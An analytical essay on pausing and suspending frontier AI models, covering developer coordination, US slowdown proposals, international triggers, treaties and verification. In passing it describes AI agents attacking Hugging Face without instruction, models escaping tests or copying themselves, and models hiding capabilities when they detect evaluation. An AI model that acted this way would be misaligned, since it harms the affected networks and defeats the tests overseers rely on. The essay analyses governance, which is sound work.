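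For a model on its maker's own servers, a short first order that expires automatically seems best. Officials could renew it if they produced evidence, and the renewed order would last until the model passed a specified test. They would have to run that test by a deadline, not counting any time during which the company withheld access. For an open-weight release, or a system that had escaped its maker's control, even the first order should not expire automatically, because officials who let either go ahead by mistake might not get a second chance to stop it.

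A developer soon comes under pressure to resume deployment. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* describes paying customers going elsewhere and a competitive gap that widened daily, while the company spent much of June meeting officials in Washington. Contracts can add to the pressure: a promise of 99.9% availability allows only 43 minutes of interruption in a 30-day month, which an 18-day suspension would far exceed. O'Brien and colleagues recommend exceptions for such emergencies, so that a developer doesn't have to choose between paying its customers and bringing back a dangerous model.

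Some of the pressure is reasonable. A former White House cybersecurity official told Bloomberg Government that broad restrictions could slow software repairs and push people towards less visible workarounds. Officials should weigh those costs when they decide how long a suspension lasts, but the costs are not evidence that the fault is gone.

### Checking whether a shutdown plan works

A reader can ask the following questions about any company's or government's plan:

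1. Has anyone switched off the model in a drill or a real emergency, and recorded how long it took?
2. Can the person on duty at 5 a.m. order the stop without waiting for the chief executive?
3. Do the shutdown controls still work if the model has broken into the company's own network?
4. Can the company block one group of users, or can it only cut off everyone?
5. Has the hospital worked without the model at its normal workload for several days?
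6. Has every cloud provider and customer with a copy confirmed during a drill that it can stop?
7. Did someone write down the release condition before the suspension, including the number of retests allowed?
8. Has the company practised bringing the model back in stages, and stopping again if the fault returns?

A dated record of a drill, including what went wrong, is much better evidence that a company can do these things than a policy stating that it can.

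## Getting rival developers to pause together

A company with a well-rehearsed shutdown plan may decide against using it because its competitors might carry on. In July 2026, Axios described the leading laboratories as facing a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, although both would be better off if they cooperated.

### Why a company may refuse to stop alone

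Suppose the invented Californian company and one rival have equally dangerous models, and each must decide whether to stop selling for 12 weeks. If both sell, each earns $200 million. If only one sells, it takes most of the other's customers and earns $350 million, while the other earns nothing. Each model on sale might also cause a disaster, which would bring lawsuits and strict new rules for the whole industry. That risk costs each company an average of $150 million per model on sale, no matter who made it.

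| Result in $ million | Rival stops | Rival sells |
|---|---|---|
| Company stops | Both 0 | Company −150, rival +200 |
| Company sells | Company +200, rival −150 | Both −100 |

Both companies would rather stop together than both sell and lose $100 million each. But each does better by selling, whatever its rival does. If the rival stops, the company makes $200 million by selling, and if the rival sells, the company loses $100 million by selling or $150 million by stopping. Because both face the same choice, both sell and lose $100 million.

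A company that doesn't want to exploit its rival can still keep selling. Suppose it would lose $250 million in staff and reputation if it kept selling after the rival had stopped, leaving it $50 million worse off overall. It would then stop if it were sure that the rival would too. If it isn't sure, it should stop only if it thinks the rival is at least 50% likely to stop.

Under a conditional pledge, "I stop if you do", both companies stop on the same day, and each resumes as soon as it sees the other selling, so neither can sell alone for long. If a breach is immediately visible, the companies can only stop together or sell together, and stopping together leaves each $100 million better off.

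The pledge fails when a breach stays hidden for too long. A company that cheats makes $200 million per 12 weeks until the other notices, then loses $100 million per 12 weeks. It breaks even if the other takes four weeks to notice, and any longer delay makes cheating profitable. If the other took six weeks, the cheating company would end the 12 weeks $50 million ahead. The honest company would lose $125 million, $25 million more than if it had never paused.

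During a pause, a company could secretly keep training a model or using it for research, though it could not secretly sell one to thousands of customers. OpenAI's own staff took weeks to understand what their agents were doing before the Hugging Face attack, and a competitor would have seen far less. Clauses about rivals in company policies have the same weakness because they depend on knowing what other developers are doing.

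### Coordinated pausing in five steps

Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing* (2023), propose that a failed test at one developer should stop similar work at all of them. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outside testers evaluate frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it and does the same with similar models. The developer also restricts access to similar models already on sale and holds back related research papers.
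3. The developer or a third party tells the other developers, who stop the same activities with their own similar models.
4. The developer isolates the model, protects it from theft, works out why it failed and makes it safer. An outside body should probably oversee this work.
5. Developers resume only when they reach a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the one that started the pause.

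Unlike a general pause, the scheme takes effect only when a model fails a test. Alaga and Schuett want failures to be rare because a pause is so intrusive, but they don't propose a threshold or say which models count as "similar". A rival could claim that its model wasn't similar because it took half as much computing power to train, even if the model broke into just as many networks. Giving the rival's model the same test would settle this better than comparing designs.

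Restarting is another weak point. Alaga and Schuett expect the other developers to want to resume before the one whose model failed. If each developer decides for itself when to resume, the least careful may restart first, and the others will again have to choose between stopping alone and racing.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some reinforcement learning for weeks, which partly resembled the scheme. But each company was responding to its own incidents and chose its own conditions for restarting, and no shared rule would require both to stop again.

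### Four ways to run the scheme

| Version | Who tests | Who checks that developers stop | Who decides on a restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Developers, outsiders or both | Nobody, apart from whistleblowers and the public | Each developer |
| Collective agreement | Outside auditor | The other developers, with contractual penalties | The developers together |
| Shared auditor | The auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
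| Legal duty | Outside auditor | Regulator | Regulator |

In the voluntary version, developers publish test results before a release, and critics press them to stop if the results look bad. This needs no contract or new law, but it is the version Alaga and Schuett like least. They think money, prestige or national interests may outweigh public pressure. Developers may also run the tests so that their models stay below the threshold, and a single company that doesn't take part might cause severe harm on its own.

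Under a collective agreement, developers sign a contract to have their models tested, report failures to one another and stop when any model fails. Alaga and Schuett doubt that frontier developers would sign. They also object to leaving public safety in private hands, and note that in many countries it is hard to force a company to keep a contract. A company could also break the contract and pay the penalty. In the invented example, if the rival kept to the agreement, a company would still profit from selling alone as long as the penalty was below $200 million. Under a variant of this approach, developers would have to promise to pause in order to be members of the Frontier Model Forum.

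Alaga and Schuett consider a shared auditor "particularly promising" because it would provide much of the benefit of a legal duty and developers might accept it. The auditor would apply the same tests and thresholds to every company, and its access to their models could help it discover breaches sooner. Their main doubt is whether companies would trust one organisation with decisions that could cost them billions of dollars. Some tests are also dangerous to run, as OpenAI discovered in July 2026, and a pause may not be a strong enough response for some models.

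If each developer hired its own auditor, the auditors would have to agree on thresholds across different tests. A company that had fallen behind might want to trigger a pause to catch up.

A legal duty to pause would probably secure the most compliance, and it is the only version that involves an elected government in the decision. Alaga and Schuett think developers should eventually have this duty. They worry that legislation may come too late, that companies will lobby to weaken it, and that regulators may not enforce it. Terms such as "dangerous capabilities" are also hard to define in a way that lasts.

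Some doubts apply to every version. Alaga and Schuett acknowledge that there is no empirical evidence for the benefits they expect. A leading company might dishonestly trigger a pause to delay its competitors. As with a limit on pretraining loss, capabilities might jump when the pause ended. A developer could release a different model from the one the auditor tested. OpenAI, for example, deployed a different version of GPT-4 from the one outsiders had tested before its release. An auditor could guard against this by comparing digital fingerprints of the tested and deployed weights.

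### The problem with competition law

A joint pause is an agreement between rivals to sell less, which competition law exists partly to prevent. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between companies that restrict competition, and section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits unreasonable restraints of trade. If two developers paused together, a bank in Frankfurt that used both could complain that it had lost both suppliers at once.

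Alaga and Schuett warn that American courts may reject a defence based on the public benefits of a pause. In 1978, the US Supreme Court rejected a similar defence from an engineering society, which argued that competitive bidding would endanger public safety.

The conditional pledge works only if each company's decision depends on the other's, and a competition authority would look for exactly that dependence. Much of Alaga and Schuett's advice weakens the dependence. They suggest that companies make independent pledges without discussing them, avoid announcing plans to pause when they report a dangerous capability, and never retaliate against a company that stays out.

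A better solution is for an auditor or regulator to tell developers about a failed test, so that they can all still respond to the same result. This lowers the legal risk but doesn't remove it, because courts can find an unlawful agreement between rivals even if they deal only through a middleman.

Alaga and Schuett, who stress that they are not competition lawyers, also suggest consulting the authorities in advance and exploring a limited exemption like those other industries have received. In the United States, an exemption would be safer than consultation, because customers and competitors can sue even if the authorities have no objection. A legal duty to pause would largely avoid the antitrust problem, because companies obeying the same order have not made an agreement with each other.

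### The calls to slow down in 2026

In July 2026, employees of the leading developers asked the US government to help solve the coordination problem. Their open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", had 1,134 signatories when it appeared on July 28 (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026). Signatories included Amodei and staff from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. By the next day, the letter had more than 1,200 (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

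The signatories wanted the government to support an international effort to build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary, but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Such tools could make a conditional pledge workable if they revealed a breach quickly enough. OpenAI endorsed the aim in a statement that thezvi quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. It believed that "at some point in the future" AI progress might become so fast that the world would need to pace it, which is too vague a threshold to act on.

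Amodei went further in September and called for the slowdown itself. According to White in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*, Amodei wrote in his essay that the Hugging Face attack and AI's growing role in improving AI had convinced him. He hoped to gain "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability. He proposed that companies bring in outside evaluators and that developers in democratic countries coordinate their safety standards, with international agreements to follow.

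Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI all backed the call. Altman promised to give independent evaluators "employee-like access", as Anthropic planned to do. Hassabis said the direction was correct but parts of the plan needed another look. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, supported independent evaluators but said a handful of entities must not control AI.

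The promise about evaluators is more valuable than the general support for slowing down. It is hard to show that a company has broken a promise to go slower, because nobody knows how fast it would otherwise have gone. An evaluator with an employee's access might notice a hidden training run within days, well within the four weeks that made cheating profitable in the hypothetical example. But White also reports that Anthropic had decided not to submit its Claude Mythos 5.1 model to the UK's AI Security Institute for testing.

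### The White House Accord

On September 29, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection that each company should set up:

- controls that monitor what its models can do and stop them from hacking other systems;
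- an internal team that checks the controls;
- an outside auditor or evaluator that assesses them independently;
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the work.

The Accord sets no capability threshold or other agreed trigger for a pause, and it does not require a company whose model fails a test to stop or to warn the others. The closest provision is a promise to fix any problems that the checks reveal, which a company could keep without taking its model off sale. The text starts from a principle that is almost the opposite of a joint pause, that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely" (webindia123, *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence*, 2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

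The Accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the White House published the dates the six companies had accepted. By December 31, each is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have convened its board committee. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could therefore meet every deadline before any audit was complete.

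The audits could still become the basis for a coordinated pause. Alaga and Schuett suggest audit contracts could include a standard clause letting the auditor notify other developers of a failed test. If the six companies added that clause and a duty to stop, they would have much of the shared-auditor version, although different auditors would need common thresholds. The companies have also agreed to meet regularly on safety standards, and could choose a threshold at those meetings. But the Accord creates no legal requirements, so a pause they arranged there could still break competition law.

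### Slowing American developers by law

The US government could instead impose a slowdown on every American developer at once. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, August 2026) argues that it could do this with essentially no further preparation, though preparation would make the slowdown cheaper and more effective. The paper's proposals are tentative.

The government could temporarily forbid companies from improving their frontier models, including those they use only internally. It could enforce this by requiring them to use all their computing power to run existing models for customers. Lifland and colleagues see this as a stopgap.

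A longer-lasting rule would set minimum shares of computing power, for example 70% for serving customers and 25% for safety research. A company with 100,000 chips would then have at most 5,000 for everything else, including training stronger models. Auditors would check that the company had published nearly all the code and results from its safety research, so they would not have to judge whether each project was really about safety. Few companies would pass off other work as safety research if that meant giving valuable discoveries to their rivals. The government would also measure the models' capabilities and adjust the shares if progress was too fast or too slow.

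As an alternative to minimum shares, companies could wait a long time before using a model for AI research, perhaps nine months from the end of its training. Anthropic has adopted a wait of 14 days. The longer wait would also delay when a very capable model could sabotage research or pass on its own goals to its successor.

Lifland and colleagues consider it ideal to limit risk itself, with independent assessors checking that companies stay within the limit. A company with strong evidence of safety could then keep advancing. They concede that such assessments are subjective, so an incompetent or malicious government could misuse them. Their example of a limit is an existential risk below 1% per month, but a company that stayed at 1% for a year would run a total risk of about 11%.

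Under any of these rules, neither company in the two-company example could legally carry on while the other stopped, and auditors would look for breaches.

American law cannot directly slow Chinese developers, and they might catch up. Alaga and Schuett thought in 2023 that this concern was overblown. They expected any pause to be short, US export controls to limit China's supply of chips, and fear of the Communist Party to discourage Chinese companies from building frontier models. The last reason looks weak now that China's foreign ministry has dismissed Amodei's call as "fearmongering" and said that the country has no plans to slow down. A joint slowdown is also unlikely soon, since Trump has rejected calls to cooperate, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

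Lifland and colleagues reply that slowing American developers would slow Chinese ones as well. Chinese companies would be training their models on the answers of weaker American models, and would have worse methods and weights to steal. How much this would slow them depends on how much of China's progress comes from copying.

Suppose Chinese developers are eight months behind and American developers halve their pace. If Chinese progress does not depend on American work, Chinese developers catch up in 16 months, and the slowdown has by then delayed American progress by eight months. If half of Chinese progress comes from copying and slows along with the American frontier, they catch up in 32 months and the delay reaches 16 months. On these invented figures, the United States could gain Amodei's extra year without losing its lead in the second case but not the first, and it could not gain two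 years in either.

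## Agreeing on triggers between states

American law can slow every American developer at once, but a trigger that also covers Chinese, European or Korean companies requires governments to agree. They can share four things:

- information about incidents, so that Seoul hears what an agent did in Frankfurt;
- test methods, so that both run the same ten simulated networks;
- a threshold, so that both count three break-ins as too many;
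- a duty to act, so that both must suspend a model that reaches three.

Agreeing on a test, a threshold or a response does not settle the other two. Governments that use the same test can set different threshold scores, and even if they share a threshold, one can suspend deployment when a model reaches it while another sends the developer a letter.

### What governments share so far

| Arrangement | What it shares | Result by December 2026 |
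|---|---|---|
| Network of national AI institutes | Test methods | Joint tests, but no thresholds |
| US–China channel | Information about incidents | An agreement to set it up, and a dialogue |
| UN scientific panel and dialogue | Scientific assessments and a place to discuss them | A 40-member panel with no power over models |
| Seoul ministerial statement, 2024 | A promise to develop thresholds | No agreed threshold |
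| Red-line proposals | Draft thresholds | Support from scientists and public figures, but no commitment from governments |
| US–China nuclear accord, 2024 | A limit on one use of AI | A statement by two presidents |

Nine countries and the EU launched the network of AI safety institutes in November 2024. Its members have tested models together, partly to learn why teams get different results from the same model. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The American and British institutes have also jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) take those tests as proof that public bodies can audit models and share what they find. But the British institute has said that its evaluations can't certify a model as safe. It also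 depends on companies' cooperation, which Anthropic withheld for Claude Mythos 5.1.

The network also leaves out China, as *US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty* points out. The two countries with the most advanced models therefore have no shared forum for comparing test results.

On September 25, 2026, after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a plan for a "bilateral communication channel" with China for AI incidents, and China confirmed it the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which also set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. The White House expected the next exchange "by November 2026" and Beijing "in November 2026". The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Naharnet's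 *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026) described the summit as producing few breakthroughs.

Neither announcement of the channel defines an incident or sets a deadline for reporting one. If a Chinese developer's agents escaped from a test next month, Beijing could treat the matter as internal, as Washington could have done with the Hugging Face attack in July. The criteria for international escalation described earlier could fill that gap without a treaty. The channel is still worth having, and is about as much as anyone could expect. Before the talks, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, had advised the two governments to share their worries about losing control of models and warned against expecting a treaty.

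The United Nations has less to do with individual models. In August 2025 the General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with the first dialogue planned for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. The Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026 over American opposition. The panel's annual report is supposed to inform policy without prescribing it, so the panel could help governments agree on what a test result means but can't tell them to act on one.

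Red lines come closest to a shared trigger, at least on paper. The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together Chinese and Western scientists, who proposed five at a meeting in Beijing in March 2024. No AI system should

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help;
- take actions to gain undue power;
- substantially help people to design weapons of mass destruction;
- carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm;
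- consistently mislead its makers or regulators about whether it could cross one of the other lines.

These thresholds are defined in words, without numbers. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to, but whether they crossed the line on cyberattacks depends on how much damage counts as "serious". The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which more than 200 prominent people signed in September 2025, left governments to choose the lines and asked them to reach an enforceable agreement by the end of 2026. Governments have not yet reached one, and only weeks remain.

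*The Window Before the Workarounds* (China Focus, 2026) recounts one limit that states have agreed on. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that a human, not AI, must control the decision to use a nuclear weapon. They could agree because neither wanted to give AI that control. The agreement requires no testing, and neither side can check that the other is keeping it.

### Three treaty designs

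Several groups have drafted stronger arrangements, but conditions for treaties are poor. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces expired in February 2026 without a successor, and this year's review of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) ended without consensus. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) reports both setbacks but suggests that concern about AI has created some momentum for cooperation outside traditional arms control.

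Scholefield and colleagues propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that would not affect most AI development. National AI safety institutes would set a compute threshold and revise it as training methods improved. Any model above the threshold, civilian or military, would undergo audits during development, including tests by public bodies with access to its inner workings. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, the member states would have to make sure development paused.

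*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of training and ban dangerous research, while letting people keep using today's AI applications. These restrictions would apply without a bad test result to trigger them, so the proposal is closer to a general pause than to a suspension. A closely related text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, sets the training limit at 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

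| | Conditional treaty | Superintelligence agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Training compute brings audits; a finding of unacceptable risk brings a pause | Training compute above a limit, or prohibited research |
| Who decides | The institutes | The member states in advance, through the limit |
| Duty | Each state pauses the model's development | Each state prevents the training or research |
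| Verification | Cloud providers' reports, customs and financial data, remote monitoring, inspections | Tracking AI chips and checking how people use them |
| Response to a breach | Not specified; trade and shared benefits reward membership | In the related draft, sanctions and similar measures first, then sabotage or force as a last resort |

The conditional treaty's most important clause is unclear about who bears the burden of proof. It says institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which puts the burden on the developer. But it requires states to pause development only if the institutes determine that the risk is unacceptable, which puts the burden on the institutes. If a test were inconclusive, the model would be held back under the first wording but could continue under the second. The clause also doesn't specify whether one institute's finding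 is enough.

The superintelligence agreement mostly avoids this problem, because inspectors can count chips and operations more reliably than they can judge danger. But it also stops large models that may be harmless, and it needs constant revision to catch small ones that are dangerous. The limit is also hard to agree on. Scholefield and colleagues found proposals for international thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold spread. The annotated draft describes its numbers as guesses and suggests that governments might settle them outside the treaty, much as each country negotiated the details of nuclear inspections with the International Atomic Energy Agency.

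Under a framework convention, states would agree on general duties first and add detailed protocols later. The first agreement may require little. The Council of Europe's 2024 AI convention, the first legally binding treaty on AI, requires its members to consider whether certain uses need a moratorium or ban, but lets each decide for itself.

Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, place the constraints on the process of developing and deploying frontier models, and argue that others can verify, report on and independently audit compliance. The companion piece, Just Security's *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (2026), presents mutual restraint as the rational choice for each state. Auditing a process is practical because two auditors are more likely to agree on whether a company isolated its test computers than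 on whether its model is too dangerous. But a company can follow every step and still produce a dangerous model. The value of an audit also depends on who can declare a failure, what a state must then do and what happens if it refuses.

A fourth proposal would apply restrictions earlier. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026), who chaired a risk group at the Financial Action Task Force, the international anti-money-laundering body, suggests that the two countries agree on warning signs instead of a permanent limit on the pace of AI development. The proposed signs are rapid growth in AI's share of AI research, attempts to manipulate evaluations, sharp progress toward dangerous biological or hacking skills, and unusual jumps in computing use. Specified work would slow or pause once the signs showed danger approaching faster than safeguards could keep up.

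An early trigger leaves more time to act, which matters if a model might copy itself or evade control. But one possible trigger, AI's share of AI research, is hard to measure even from inside a company, as METR found at Anthropic. A jump in computing use is easier to see, so an agreement might sensibly start with that.

### Why a shared threshold can give different findings

Even if Brussels and Seoul both adopt the hypothetical company's threshold of three networks, they may get different results from the same model by chance. A model that gets into 40% of networks on average will get into at least three in about 83% of ten-network tests and fall short in the other 17%.

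Suppose two authorities each detect a dangerous model 80% of the time, with independent errors. Both detect it in 64% of cases (0.8 × 0.8) and both miss it in 4% (0.2 × 0.2), so they agree in only 68% of cases. In the remaining 32%, only one authority detects the danger, so a bank in Frankfurt loses access to the model while a shipbuilder in Busan keeps it, or the reverse, although neither government has broken its promise.

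More members make unanimity rarer. Five authorities would all agree about 33% of the time, and ten would agree about 11% of the time.

Governments could deal with this in several ways. In the table, each authority also wrongly flags a safe model 5% of the time.

| Rule for two authorities | Dangerous model suspended in both | Suspended in one | Suspended in neither | Safe model suspended somewhere |
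|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each decides alone | 64% | 32% | 4% | 9.75% |
| One joint test | 80% | 0% | 20% | 5% |
| Mutual recognition of one authority's test | 80% | 0% | 20% | 5% |
| Either finding binds both | 96% | 0% | 4% | 9.75% |
| Both must find danger | 64% | 0% | 36% | 0.25% |

Diplomats might be most comfortable with the last rule, because no government would have to act on a finding it disputed. It also stops the fewest dangerous models, missing more than a third of them.

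A joint test removes the disagreement but also the second chance to notice a danger. If the two teams bring different skills, the joint test could detect more than 80%. The company also has to prepare for only one test. The American and British tests show that close allies can test models together. American and Chinese officials would find this much harder, because a model's weights are among the most valuable secrets either country has.

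Mutual recognition needs less sharing, because one institute runs the test and the others accept its result. Scholefield and colleagues expect institutes to need it, since the deepest tests may require security clearances and access that only the developer's home country will grant. But the home country also gains most from the developer's sales. If commercial pressure cut the home institute's detection rate to 60%, every country that relied on it would miss 40% of dangerous models.

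If any one member's finding of danger binds all the others, the group will miss the fewest dangerous models but have the most false alarms. With ten members, a safe model would have about a 40% chance of failing at least one member's test. Requiring three of the ten to find danger would cut the chance of a false alarm to about 1% and still catch almost every dangerous model.

The last figure is too optimistic to rely on because it assumes that the authorities' errors are independent. A model that does not display a capability when it detects a test may mislead all ten authorities at once. Sharing test methods makes this more likely, because every authority's tests then miss the same things. The institutes would do better to report results in a common format but keep some of their tests different.

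The best rule for two authorities is probably a temporary version of the binding rule. Either authority could suspend a model in both countries for 14 days while a third tested it, and the suspension would continue if at least two of the three found the model dangerous. On the same assumptions, the initial suspension would catch 96% of dangerous models, and about 90% of all dangerous models would stay suspended after the 14 days. Nearly 10% of safe models would be suspended, but fewer than 1% for longer than 14 days. The EU's procedure for national bans is similar in that one country can act first and the others can object.

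The American order of June 2026 took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline worldwide, though no international agreement gave one state's finding that effect. The EU and South Korea had no formal say in starting or ending the suspension. Rasser notes that the United States has no trusted, standardised process for evaluating such risks. Other governments would want one before they agreed to treat an American finding as their own.

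### Checking compliance across borders

How easily one state can check another's compliance depends on what the other has promised to stop. If a government suspends public sales of a model, foreign customers notice within minutes. A halt to a large training run is harder to confirm, but other states can look for the data centre full of chips and the electricity that such a run needs. A developer's internal use of a model is hardest to check, because from outside, a data centre running a suspended model to design its successor may look the same as one serving customers.

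Scholefield and colleagues rank customs and financial intelligence as the most feasible method, followed by remote sensing, inspections and controls built into hardware. They also suggest challenge inspections, which the Chemical Weapons Convention allows when one member suspects another of violating it. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions but still concludes that states could verify many agreements without speculative advances in technology. Some could be verified with existing hardware, while others would need major investment.

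Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, think people can do much of the checking that others expect special chips to do. The United States and China could give auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies. This would be the most direct way to check internal use, since auditors could read records and question staff. Audits alone wouldn't find a secret programme at an undeclared site, so the two states would also need chip tracking and intelligence.

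*Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the UN secretary-general's scientific advisers, adds whistleblower protection, records that are difficult to falsify, and hardware that can confirm what a developer did. It also warns that reports from developers can't replace outside oversight. An employee may be the only person who both knows about a hidden training run and has a reason to reveal it, but whistleblower protection would do little to help in a country that treated the disclosure as espionage.

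Chinese and Western researchers have begun working on these methods together. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) divide them into oversight, technical proof and infrastructure, and start by turning broad goals into checkable claims. For example, an inspector could check that "no machine at these three sites has run these weights since Friday", but "the company has suspended its dangerous model" is too vague. Shih and colleagues acknowledge that the methods vary in maturity and that the two countries still have to find arrangements both can accept.

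Experience with nuclear arms control suggests preparing the technical work for an AI agreement even when one seems unlikely. Panda (2026) recommends this in *Trust, but P(verify)* and proposes an exchange between verification experts. Definitions and mechanics are among the most tedious and most critical parts of an agreement. Experts could work out now what counts as one training run, or when a modified model becomes a new one, without waiting for either president to support a treaty.

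### Objections to binding agreements

Secrecy is an obstacle on both sides. Some Chinese commentators fear that requests for safety data are a ruse to obtain technology, according to *MAD problem*, and American companies have the same fear about China. Details of a test for biological weapons capabilities could also help somebody build such a weapon. But a suspension trigger needs only a small part of this information. The home institute could send its counterpart the score, the date and a digital fingerprint of the weights, without sharing the test questions or the model. The counterpart would have to trust the score, so secrecy makes states more likely to rely on mutual recognition and makes its weakness harder to fix.

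Under the conditional treaty, each state would enforce the pause on its own territory, even if an international body carried out inspections. The sovereignty objection, that no government will let foreigners shut down its leading companies, therefore doesn't apply. A harder problem is that some governments, including those of the United States and the United Kingdom, have no AI law that would let them keep a promise to enforce a pause. Either country would need new legislation before it could reliably carry out a treaty duty, and a treaty partner would be right to ask for that legislation first.

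Critics worry most about cheating. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) begin their case against any agreement, *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, by observing that AI can greatly increase a state's power. A state that secretly kept going while its rival stopped might therefore gain a great deal. Wagman replies that perfect verification is impossible, but also unnecessary if cheating is likely enough to be discovered and the consequences are serious enough.

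A hypothetical example shows when that reply works. Suppose a secret programme is worth 100 to a state if it goes undetected, but the state would lose 300 in trade and access to chips if it were discovered. Cheating is not worthwhile if the chance of discovery exceeds 25%. Four inspections a year, each with a 10% chance of finding the programme, would be enough, because their combined chance is 34%. But if the programme were worth 3,000, the chance of discovery would have to exceed 91%. Modest inspections can therefore protect an agreement about ordinary commercial advantage, but not one about a technology that either side expects to be decisive.

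Supporters of a ban on superintelligence have a different answer. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on a treaty proposal, assumes that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten people everywhere. If so, a state that cheated would endanger itself as well as its rival. This gives both governments a good reason for restraint if they believe it, but it would not deter a government that expects to control its own system. The argument also hardly applies to hacking tools, which a state can use against others while staying fairly safe itself.

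The remaining objection is that the strongest state will write the rules to stay ahead. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in *MAD problem*, says Chinese strategists are generally sceptical of agreements with a technologically superior partner. They remember the "unequal treaties" of the 19th century and fear deals that could keep China in second place. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) agrees that China won't accept permanent second place, but concludes that the United States should be ready to threaten "throttling" to encourage a mutual deal on pacing AI. Such a threat might persuade China to negotiate, but it would also confirm its strategists' suspicions. Amodei likewise wants to coordinate with China on safety while keeping export controls on chips.

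A capability threshold would restrain the leader first. American models are ahead, so US developers would probably reach the threshold sooner and have to stop, while Chinese developers could continue until they reached it too. The gap would narrow during the pause, which should reassure Beijing more than Washington. In this respect the trigger differs from export controls, which are meant to preserve the gap.

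China Books Review's *Before parity* builds on this by proposing a "defensive catch-up period", which a developer's country would observe when a new model crossed a clearly defined threshold above the current state of the art. Beijing would promise to do the same if a Chinese model took the lead. The article expresses doubt that credible governance talks can happen before China has comparable capabilities. Its proposal is more modest than any of the treaties and could be easier to accept, because each side would be asking the other for time to repair its defences rather than permission to build.

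## Whether shared triggers prevent divergent and evasive responses

No group of governments has suspended a frontier model under a shared trigger, so there is no direct evidence of whether one would lead countries to respond consistently. The nearest evidence comes from AI services that some countries halted but others did not, and from public health and aviation emergencies for which states had already agreed on common rules.

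### AI services that some countries halted

Italy stopped ChatGPT in 2023 under the EU's data protection law. According to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*, the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, issued an urgent order on March 30 against processing Italian users' data, after a report on March 20 that a breach had affected users' conversations and subscribers' payment details. According to Mondaq, the Garante issued the order because OpenAI had not told people clearly how it used their data for training and had no adequate legal basis for using it. ChatGPT went offline in Italy at the start of April.

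The conditions for ChatGPT's return were specific enough for an outsider to check most of them. In its April 12 statement *ChatGPT*, Garante privacy gave OpenAI until April 30 to publish a clear notice, ask users to confirm their age, and let people correct or erase false information about themselves. OpenAI had until September 30 to add an age verification system. Chan (2023) reported for the Associated Press that OpenAI met the April conditions and ChatGPT returned on April 28.

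The same law applied in all 27 EU member states, but only Italy blocked ChatGPT. The European authorities set up a joint task force, which continued to review OpenAI after service resumed in Italy, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy, but OpenAI still under review* (2023). OpenAI had no main office in the EU at the time, so no single authority could take the lead, and each member state enforced the law separately.

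Regulators also responded in different ways to DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, in 2025. The company replied to the Garante that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On January 30 the Garante ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, with no end date. The French and Irish authorities asked questions but did not restrict the service. South Korea's privacy regulator persuaded DeepSeek to suspend new downloads of its app from February 15, though existing users could keep using it. Downloads resumed on April 28, after the company had revised its privacy policy.

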